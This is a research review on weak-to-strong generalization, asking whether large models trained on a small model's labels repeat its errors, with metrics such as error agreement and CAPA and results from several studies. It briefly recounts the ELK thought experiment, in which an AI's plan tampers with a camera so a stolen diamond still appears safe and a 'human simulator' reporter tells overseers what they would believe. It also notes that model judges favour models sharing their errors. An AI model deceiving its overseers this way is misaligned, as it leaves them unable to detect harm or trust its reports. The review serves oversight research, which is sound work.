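# Whether strong models trained on weak-model labels learn to imitate their supervisor's errors

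## The question and the experimental setup

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trained on a less capable model's answers becomes more accurate than that model. A typical experiment uses simple science questions. A small language model is given a question and a proposed answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It is wrong on a good share of the questions. Researchers then take a far larger model that could do much better on the same questions and train it on the small model's answers as if they were correct. The larger model might learn to answer science questions well despite these errors, but it might also learn to repeat them. This report is about how far it repeats the small model's errors, and which ones.

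The problem comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Some of their ratings would be wrong, and the assistant would train on those too. The team, then at OpenAI, wanted to study a version of this problem before such systems existed, so they used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

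### Three training runs

The models in these experiments go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and much else in the process. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not by default perform a particular task, such as marking answers right or wrong. In finetuning, researchers train the model further on a much smaller set of labeled examples of one task, adjusting its internal weights so that its outputs move closer to the labels. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans a factor of ten million.

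Their science questions come from SciQ, a multiple-choice dataset and one of 22 language datasets they converted to a common format. They turned each question into pairs of the question and one candidate answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They balanced the two labels, so random guessing scores 50%. They replaced the base model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has an output for each label. They split the dataset in half, keeping pairs that share a question together.

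In the first run, the researchers create the weak supervisor by finetuning a small model on the first half of the data with correct labels. The supervisor then predicts labels for the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels. The researchers split the data because a model does unusually well on examples it was trained on, so its labels for those examples would contain too few of the mistakes they want to study. For the language tasks, the weak labels are "soft", meaning that each is a probability rather than a yes or no.

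In the second run, the researchers finetune a large model, the strong student, on the second half with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. They use no correct labels in its training, and on the language tasks they decide when to stop by measuring how well it matches weak labels on a held-out validation set.

The third run finetunes the same large model on correct labels to estimate the strong ceiling, which is how well the model can do the task under good supervision. In a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given the week the paper came out, Burns described the ceiling as the model "trying its best". That description is loose, because a different training method might get better results from the same model.

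The researchers then give all three models the same test and mark it against correct answers. They can do this only because they chose tasks with known answers. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) note that such labels would not be available in the case that motivates the work, where a superhuman model solves tasks that people cannot evaluate. The experimenter can use correct labels to measure the results, but a method that needed them to train the student could not be used in that case.

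The experiments repeat the same three runs on other tasks. In chess puzzles, the weak label is the move the supervisor gives the highest likelihood. In reward modelling, the step of RLHF that trains a model to predict human preferences, the weak label is the supervisor's estimate of which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, Burns and colleagues defined a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

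PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a model's performance on the test, usually its accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

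Because PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling in the example were 64% instead of 90%, a one-point change in student accuracy would shift PGR by 0.25. PGR also reflects only the number of errors. On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor in the example misses 400 and the student misses 280, but PGR doesn't show how many of the 280 are among the 400. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, and so would a student that missed 400 other questions. Distinguishing these two students requires comparing each one's answers with the supervisor's item by item, as agreement measures do.

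In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* used the same setup and score with two small open-weights Qwen models, one as the teacher and one as the student.

### Two opposed expectations

There is a simple reason to expect the student to copy its supervisor's errors: the training procedure rewards it for doing so. Take an invented pair, "In which organelle does photosynthesis take place?" with the candidate answer "the mitochondrion". The answer is wrong, but the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.8 of being right. Finetuning scores the student with a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make small. If the student's own probability is f, its loss on this pair is

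−0.8 ln f − 0.2 ln(1 − f)

and the loss is smallest at f = 0.8, the supervisor's own mistaken value. There the student's loss is about 0.50. A student that correctly gave the answer a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of about 1.86. On this example, then, training pushes the student away from the truth. Burns and colleagues reason that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement of the work, put the same worry in plain terms: the strong model may just learn to imitate all the errors its supervisor makes.

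The opposite expectation rests on what the large model learned in pretraining. It has read a great deal about science, and its internal state when it processes the photosynthesis pair may already encode that the answer is wrong. This is what researchers mean when they say that a model "knows" something or "represents" a task. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that a model that can generate complicated code should intuitively also know whether that code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the many things the student could report about a question and an answer is wanted, without teaching it any science. Labels that are right more often than not may be enough for that. This is usually called elicitation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that work in the area typically assumes the strong model already has good representations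 of the task, which the weak supervisor is there to draw out.

The disagreement is about which of two rules the student learns. The first is roughly "report whether the answer is correct". The student may have most of what it needs for this rule before finetuning, but the supervisor's many mistakes are exceptions to it in the weak labels. The second is "report what the supervisor would output", which fits every label, but the student may have to learn the supervisor's habits from a limited number of examples. The loss favours the second rule, while the student's starting point may favour the first, and the setup doesn't determine in advance which effect is stronger.

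Burns told his audience that he had "conflicting intuitions" about the outcome. Deep learning had often generalized more benignly than there was reason to expect, he said, citing language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). But he also had in mind the many known ways in which deep learning models fail. He found it equally natural that a model would output what it knows and that a model trained to imitate a weak one would do no better than the weak one. This tension remains in the literature. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still introduces the subject by pointing out that the training explicitly fits the strong model to the weak model's labels.

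### The human simulator and the direct translator

The same two expectations had appeared two years earlier in theoretical work on alignment, with a person as the supervisor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people.

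Some plans have bad outcomes that look good on camera. A plan might end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some form account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how to extract this information. They first propose adding a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train it on simple situations in which they are confident about what happened, hoping that it would still answer honestly in situations they cannot follow.

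Two very different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two in a pair of situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both situations, while the direct translator answers yes when the diamond is safe and no when it is gone.

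If every training label is correct, the two reporters give the same answers in training and get the same loss. A single wrong label gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator contradicts it. Christiano had made this argument earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he also gave a second reason for concern. A system that has to predict people for other purposes can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, but it may have to build the machinery for honest translation from scratch.

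In the weak-to-strong experiments, a small model takes the human's role, and a student that has learned to predict how this weak supervisor would classify each example is doing what the human simulator does. Burns and colleagues make this connection explicitly. In the SmartVault thought experiment, nobody can check the reporter's answer in the cases that matter, but here the experimenter has both the correct answers and the supervisor's answers. A simulator and a translator would answer differently on every test question the supervisor gets wrong, so the experimenter can measure which one the student resembles. The experiment also needs no human labellers, so it is quick to repeat, and it works with any pair of models on any task with known answers.

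Christiano had proposed a similar test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, also from 2021. He suggested taking a model that had learned to predict English and French text and finetuning it to answer questions in English about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences. Bilingual speakers would then check whether it also answered questions about tone accurately, though it had not been trained on them. He expected more mundane failures of generalization to show up before models told people what they wanted to hear, which he did not expect from a model of GPT-3's generation. He thought the mundane failures were worth studying too.

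Burns and colleagues test only part of the original worry, because their version puts the errors into the training labels. Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside for most of their report. They saw several promising ways to reduce or tolerate such mistakes, such as training an AI critic to point out possible errors in human labels, and they thought that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. The supervisor is also different. A future system trained on human writing would have had ample opportunity to learn how people think and err, while a student in these experiments has had little training that would teach it the habits of a small language model. Burns and colleagues discuss this difference under the name "imitation saliency".

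## How copied errors are measured

PGR does not measure how many mistakes a student shares with its supervisor, so researchers compare the two models' answers item by item. Counting the shared mistakes is easier than estimating how many two models would share if neither had copied the other. Much of the research on that estimate comes from outside the weak-to-strong literature.

### Agreement and error agreement

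Agreement is the share of test items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. The student should match only the supervisor's correct answers, so researchers measure agreement separately on the items the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong. Agreement on supervisor-correct items is the share of those items that the student also gets right. Error agreement is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student also gives.

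On a two-way task, such as judging whether a proposed answer is true or false, these two shares and the supervisor's accuracy determine everything else. Write w for the supervisor's accuracy, c for agreement on the items it gets right, and e for error agreement. Total agreement is a weighted average of c and e:

agreement = w·c + (1 − w)·e

The student is correct whenever it matches a correct supervisor. It is also correct whenever it departs from a mistaken one, because only one other answer exists and that answer is the right one. So

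student accuracy = w·c + (1 − w)·(1 − e)

For example, a student might agree with its supervisor on 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the supervisor is 70% accurate on a test of 1,000 items, the student matches 665 of its 700 correct answers and gets the other 35 items wrong. The student also repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and corrects the other 120. Agreement is (665 + 180)/1,000, or 84.5%, and student accuracy is (665 + 120)/1,000, or 78.5%.

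This student beats its supervisor by 8.5 points while repeating most of the supervisor's errors. The gain is the 120 corrections minus the 35 new mistakes. With c at 95%, the student could repeat up to 88% of the supervisor's errors and still be slightly more accurate than the supervisor. A positive PGR is therefore not evidence against copying.

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives a relation that helps when a paper publishes only totals:

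agreement − student accuracy = (1 − w)·(2e − 1)

Agreement exceeds student accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of its supervisor's errors. In the example, the difference is 6 points, which gives e = 60%. A looser check uses only agreement and supervisor accuracy. A student that answered every item correctly would agree with this supervisor on 70% of the test, so agreement of 84.5% means that both models are wrong on at least 14.5% of the items. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, agreement was often higher than supervisor accuracy.

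### Errors the models would share anyway

A student model can make the same error as its supervisor without having learned it from the supervisor's labels, so error agreement alone does not measure copying. Some questions are hard or badly worded, or have a wrong answer that sounds right. A small model gets these wrong, and a large model may too, even if it has never seen the small model's labels.

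Studies of image recognition show that two networks can make similar errors without one having copied the other. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared sixteen standard image classifiers and found that they tended to fail on the same images whatever their architecture. A follow-up, *Trivial or impossible* (2021), reports a controlled experiment that changed one ingredient of training at a time, such as the architecture or the optimiser. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect overlap, the networks' errors overlapped at about 0.7 regardless of the change. Changing the architecture made no more difference than random variation from the graphics hardware. The proposed explanation is that the images divide sharply into easy ones that nearly every network gets right and hard ones that nearly every network gets wrong.

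A student can make the same errors as its supervisor without having copied them. The strong ceiling, which is the strong model trained on correct labels, provides an estimate of how often this happens. It isn't trained on the weak labels, so any errors it shares with the supervisor must have another source. Researchers can therefore subtract the ceiling's error agreement with the supervisor from the student's to estimate how much of the student's agreement comes from copying.

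Suppose that the ceiling in the example has 88% accuracy, and that its 120 errors include 90 of the 300 that the supervisor makes:

| | Wrong where supervisor is right (700 items) | Wrong where supervisor is wrong (300 items) | Accuracy | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 35 | 180 | 78.5% | 60% |
| Ceiling | 30 | 90 | 88% | 30% |

If the ceiling's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would get about 12% of the 300 items wrong, the same as its overall error rate. It gets 30% wrong because hard items are hard for both models. The student gets 60% wrong, which is 30 percentage points, or 90 items, more than the ceiling. The weak labels are a plausible cause of those 90 errors, which are half the student's raw count of 180.

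Not all of the excess is copying. Training on labels that are 30% wrong can make a model worse in general, and a worse model will make most of its additional mistakes on difficult items, which are the ones its supervisor tends to miss. The first column of the table gives a partial check. The student makes only five more mistakes there than the ceiling does, so it has not become much worse in general. A stricter control would be to train another student on labels with the same number of errors, placed at random.

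### Why several wrong options help

On a task with two possible answers, each item has only one wrong answer. A student that has learned the supervisor's mistake therefore gives the same answer as one that misreads the question or guesses badly. Error agreement on such tasks is the student's error rate on the items the supervisor gets wrong, and the answers alone cannot show whether the student copied an error or made it for another reason.

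When a question has more than two options, which wrong answer the student picks can help show whether it copied the supervisor. If a question has k options, two models that are both wrong and pick at random among the wrong answers will pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1), which is a third for four options and a ninth for ten. If the 300 supervisor errors come from a four-option test and the student is also wrong on 180 of those items, random choice would make about 60 of the 180 match the supervisor's answer. If 150 match, something other than chance led the two models to the same wrong answers. Student accuracy no longer follows from the formula above, because a student can now disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. Converting SciQ's four-option questions to true-or-false pairs removed this evidence. Chess puzzles keep it, since a position usually allows many wrong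 moves.

Random choice is too low a baseline. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options, it was 42%, against about 13%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. If 60% is normal for four-option questions, 108 of the 180 joint errors in the example would match without any copying, and the unexplained excess would be 42 items instead of 90.

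The normal rate of matching errors also depends on the pair of models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HuggingFace, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Weak-to-strong experiments often take supervisor and student from one model family, so they have a high baseline. Visible connections between models don't reliably predict the rate, however. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

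Faulty answer keys also inflate measured error agreement. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark of about 12,000 questions. The median pair of models shared wrong answers at a rate 13 standard deviations above chance. But of the seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, six had a mistaken key or more than one correct option. When two models are both right and the key is wrong, the comparison records a shared error. If 20 of the 180 repeated errors in the running example were of this kind, the true error agreement would be 160 out of 280, or 57%. Subtracting the ceiling's figure mostly removes this problem, because the faulty key will usually mark the ceiling wrong too.

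Wrong answers in the key are unlikely to be the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses Fermi estimation, in which models give a rough numerical value for a quantity instead of choosing from a list of options. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, and at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. They erred on the same items and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models of the same family, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, so the family effect may depend on the kind of task.

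Some wrong options are chosen by nearly every model and others by few, and a single average rate for a whole test hides this variation. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a baseline specific to each question. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, sampling five answers per question. For each pair of models, they computed how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. To estimate chance agreement, they measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided among the other 36 models. They averaged this rate over questions and multiplied it by the probability that both models in the pair were wrong, given that at least one was. They counted only agreement above that level as correlated failure.

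Most of the excess agreement remained under this stricter baseline. Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs fail together, so they measured how similarly the models write. They used a compression program, which can shorten two texts more when they share patterns, and removed the part of the result due only to the mix of characters. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among the least alike. Similarity in the answers' meaning predicted almost nothing on its own. For weak-to-strong work, this means that a baseline measured on one supervisor and student cannot safely be used for another pair, and that each student needs its own ceiling.

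### Scores that correct for chance

Several measures fold the correction for chance into a single number. Geirhos and colleagues call theirs error consistency. It looks only at whether each model is right or wrong on each item. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, then they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

chance = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

of the items. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

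error consistency = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the supervisor and student in the example, the share of questions that both would get right or both would get wrong by chance is 0.7 × 0.785 + 0.3 × 0.215 = 0.614. The observed share is 0.845. This equals their agreement rate because two models that are both wrong on a two-way task must have given the same answer. Error consistency is therefore (0.845 − 0.614)/(1 − 0.614), or about 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the supervisor and the ceiling.

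Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, connected this score to copying. They imagined a classifier that copies another's response with some fixed probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the copying probability. If not, it equals that probability times a factor that depends on the two accuracies. For a two-way task the result reduces to something very simple:

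copying probability = c + e − 1

In the example, the copying probability is 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55. The student's answers look like those of a model that copies its supervisor on 55% of items, right or wrong, and answers the rest independently with 89% accuracy. But the same formula gives 0.26 for the ceiling model, which was not trained on weak labels. Copying would produce the pattern of answers that the formula measures, but the same pattern also arises when the same items are hard for both models. Geirhos and colleagues treated similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to be using the same strategy.

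Error consistency has two further weaknesses. First, it cannot be high when the two models' accuracies are far apart. The student in the example could reach at most 0.78 with its supervisor, and the ceiling at most 0.48, because the ceiling makes too few mistakes to share all of the supervisor's. A student that becomes more accurate will therefore tend to score lower even if its tendency to copy errors is unchanged. Second, the score is noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 test items. Error agreement is also noisy because it uses only the items the supervisor misses. With 300 such items, a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points either way, so small differences between training methods cannot be distinguished from noise.

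Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a score that would treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and would also use the models' probabilities. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For one question, that means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products:

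observed = average over questions of [ sum over options of p₁(option) · p₂(option) ]

For chance agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let m be the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions, where k is again the number of options. Then

chance = q₁·q₂ + (1 − q₁)·(1 − q₂)·m

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The factor m says that two independent models which are both wrong will land on the same wrong option only some of the time.

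Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each with two options. The first model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on question one, and 0.8 and 0.2 on question two. The second model gives 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer is the first option on question one and the second option on question two, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Error consistency is 1. For CAPA, observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, or 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, and m is 1 because each question has one wrong option, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is 0.105/0.495, or 0.21. The models always favour the same option, but their probabilities for it are not high enough to put their agreement far above chance. With four options, m would be a third and chance agreement would fall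 to 0.37.

CAPA's chance term still assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which Kim and colleagues' figures contradict. CAPA also counts matching correct answers as agreement, whereas Tieman and Markou leave them out because they are interested only in what happens when a model fails. Their choice seems better for studying copied errors. CAPA is more useful for describing how similar two models are before training, which is how Goel and colleagues used it.

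### Similarity before training and gain after it

Goel and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong procedure with four small supervisors (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2) and three larger students (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original two-way language tasks, for 180 runs. Each task had up to 10,000 training items, split evenly between supervisor and student, and up to 5,000 test items. The students trained with the confidence loss, which adds a term that rewards confidence in the student's own answer even when it contradicts the weak label. The results therefore probably show less copying than plain finetuning would.

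Before training a student on weak labels, the researchers measured its CAPA similarity to the supervisor on separate validation items, using a version of the student with only a simple classifier fitted on top. After training, they recorded how many points of accuracy the student had gained over that version. This gain differs from PGR, which measures improvement over the supervisor. Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, so students whose errors overlapped less with their supervisor's beforehand tended to gain more accuracy.

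Differences in accuracy explain much of that correlation. A student that starts far less accurate than its supervisor has more room to improve, and its errors tend to overlap less with those of any other model. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy difference, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks and little between model pairs within a task, so the result is largely about which tasks benefit. The team had also excluded three weaker supervisors after finding that they made the student worse on some tasks. Goel and colleagues say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

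The result suggests that part of the error agreement exists before the student is trained on weak labels. If the student and supervisor already make the same mistakes, error agreement will be high after training even if the student learned few errors from the supervisor.

A second analysis bears on copying more directly. Goel and colleagues sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and a strong ceiling were right, and then looked at the trained student's accuracy in each group:

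| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling right | about 97% | 71.9% |
| Ceiling wrong | 42.2% | about 12% |

The top right cell matters most because it contains the supervisor's errors that the strong model could have avoided, as the ceiling did. The student avoided 72% of them and repeated 28%. Its accuracy on these examples was fairly stable across the 12 pairs, ranging from 68% to 77%.

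The average accuracies can also be used to estimate the raw error agreement and the ceiling's baseline. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of items and the ceilings on 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2%. Both were therefore wrong on 10.8% of items, which is about 52% of the supervisors' errors. Applying the student's accuracy in the two right-hand cells gives an error agreement of about 59% for the student. These numbers are rough because they combine averages over many tasks. The ceilings shared about 52% of the supervisors' errors without ever seeing the supervisors' labels, so the 59% doesn't show that the students learned most of those errors from the labels.

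The excess of 7 points and the 28% repetition rate differ partly because they have different denominators. As a share of the avoidable errors alone, 7 points is about 15%. The remaining difference comes from chance. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on a different half of the correct labels changes 10 or 11% of its answers. The top right cell includes only cases the ceiling gets right, so a random change there can only add to the student's apparent copying. Subtracting total error agreements lets random changes in the two directions cancel out. The true rate at which these students picked up avoidable errors is probably between 15% and 28%.

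In the table's left column, where the ceiling model was wrong, students got 42% of items right when their supervisor was right and only 12% when it was wrong. The students had evidently learned some correct answers from their supervisors that training on correct labels had not brought out. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. A student that ignored its supervisor whenever they disagreed would lose this knowledge, so lower agreement is not always an improvement.

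The measured rate of copied errors also depends on which items researchers test. On items whose weak labels the students had trained on, accuracy in the top right cell was only 56%, so the students repeated 44% of the avoidable errors, compared with 28% on new items. Only a held-out test measures whether students carry the same kind of mistake over to new questions, because on training items they may just be fitting the wrong labels.

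### Shared errors among more capable models

The baseline for error agreement seems to rise as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after accounting for company and architecture. If the trend holds for supervisors and students, raw error agreement will rise from one generation of models to the next even if the amount students copy stays the same.

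Researchers dispute whether capable models share more errors than question difficulty explains. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed this kind of leaderboard data with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked for difficulty and found that similarity was nearly constant across easy and hard questions, but their check concerned the upward trend in similarity, not its overall level.

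Jo and colleagues then showed that their correction can remove too much agreement. A question's difficulty can be inferred only from how many models miss it. When they fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, it attributed every shared error to difficulty, so those models seemed to have no excess agreement. The excess reappeared when they added models from other developers. The data could not show whether the models share blind spots or merely find the same questions hard, and Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

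Models may make the same errors because the questions are hard or because similar pretraining data gave them the same blind spots. Telling these causes apart matters to someone who wants several models to check one another, but weak-to-strong experiments can largely avoid the question. Both causes affect the ceiling (the strong model trained on correct labels) as much as the student, so subtracting the ceiling's error agreement with the supervisor from the student's removes the effect of both. Leaderboard studies have no such control because their models differ in many ways at once.

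The control needs correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. Using another model's verdicts instead would distort the result, because a judge that shares an error marks it as correct, so errors shared by the student, supervisor and judge would not be counted. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

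## What students learned from small models' labels

Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. In almost every pairing, the student became more accurate than the model that had labeled its data. Both the size of the improvement and the effect of using a larger student depended heavily on the task.

### Results by task

The table shows the results of plain finetuning, with no special method to discourage copying. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

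| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| PGR | above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | near 0 with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | rises | falls | roughly constant |

The language figures are medians over the 22 tasks. Burns and colleagues say in summary that GPT-4 recovers about half of the gap under a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability, but they report a median nearer 25% for the largest student under the smallest supervisor. Pretraining may have made these tasks unusually favourable. The team thinks GPT-4's pretraining text is highly likely to have contained questions much like those in SciQ.

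In the chess task, students trained on 50,000 puzzles labeled by the supervisor, then had to find the best first move in a position. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The ceiling rises with model size, so a larger student recovers less even if its accuracy stays flat, as it roughly did with the smallest supervisors. But some large students with much weaker supervisors chose the best move less often than the same model did without any finetuning on puzzles. PGR does not show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, not over the student's own accuracy before finetuning.

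Reward modelling gave the worst results, and it is the task closest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They left open why students did so much better on language tasks. One possible reason is that the "correct" answer in reward modelling is a labeller's preference between two responses, and models may learn such preferences less directly from pretraining than they learn science.

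### Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy

Burns and colleagues also compared the students' answers with the supervisors'. Under plain finetuning, agreement was high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes. They took this as a sign that students imitate some of their supervisors' errors.

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two models must share some errors, but the student may not have copied them. The averages that Goel and colleagues published for their open models imply that supervisor and ceiling models agreed on about 87% of test items, 8 points above the supervisors' accuracy, even though the ceiling models were not trained on weak labels.

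By the same averages, the trained students agreed with their supervisors 86 to 88% of the time, about as often as the ceilings did. The difference may be small partly because Goel and colleagues finetuned supervisor and ceiling on the same half of the correct labels, which could make their errors more alike, and trained the students with the confidence loss, which discourages copying. Even so, any two competent models would probably show high total agreement on these tasks.

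Burns and colleagues single out a handful of settings in which the confidence loss brought the student's agreement with its supervisor below the student's own accuracy. This implies that agreement usually exceeded student accuracy under plain finetuning. On a task with two possible answers, that happens only when the student repeats more than half of its supervisor's errors.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

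Changes in a student's accuracy during training are more direct evidence that students learn errors from the labels. Burns and colleagues tracked students' test accuracy on reward modelling, measured against the correct answers, over a single epoch. Accuracy usually rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of the epoch.

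This is unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model sees the same training examples many times and memorises them. In a single epoch, the student sees each example only once, and the test examples are new to it. If its test accuracy falls, it must have learned something general from the weak labels that makes its answers worse, most likely the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

To measure how much the extra training hurt, the researchers picked the point in each run where accuracy on correct labels peaked, a form of early stopping. On reward modelling, stopping there gave a PGR about 5 percentage points higher than training to the end. On the language tasks, the gain was about 15 points over training to the end and about 10 points over stopping based on the weak labels, the team's usual rule for these tasks. The student keeps getting better at predicting its supervisor's labels after it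 has started to get worse at the task.

These gains are probably a little too high, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the peak of a noisy curve is partly due to luck. Accuracy curves also cannot show which errors the student has picked up, since accuracy would fall whether the student was repeating its supervisor's mistakes or losing its pretrained knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) takes up the second possibility, citing the need for early stopping as its reason for analysing how a student preserves features it learned in pretraining.

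In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models for longer. The models learned to tell a harmless response from a rejected one, using 4,000 weakly labeled examples. One series of students learned from Pythia-70M, which was 92.45% accurate, and another from GPT-2-Base, which was 90.95% accurate. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, ended below its supervisor.

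Yao and colleagues attribute this last result to the large model's capacity to overfit the weak labels. Copying alone cannot explain it, because a student that reproduced every one of GPT-2-Base's answers would have scored exactly 90.95%. GPT-2-XL must also have gotten some items wrong that its supervisor got right.

### Larger students repeat fewer errors

Burns and colleagues were most surprised to find that larger students agreed less with their supervisor, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. On the language tasks and reward modelling, the trend was clearest on the items the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared when the researchers compared probabilities instead of final answers, and total agreement fell with student size on chess as well. The researchers did not use early stopping for any of these students.

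This can be consistent with the finding that accuracy declines most when the gap between the models is large. A large student may start with far fewer of the supervisor's errors than a small student, pick some up during training, and still end with fewer.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. On this reading, the supervisor's errors form a complicated pattern that the student cannot easily represent, while the correct answers form a simple one. The team tested the idea further with artificial errors that were easier or harder to imitate.

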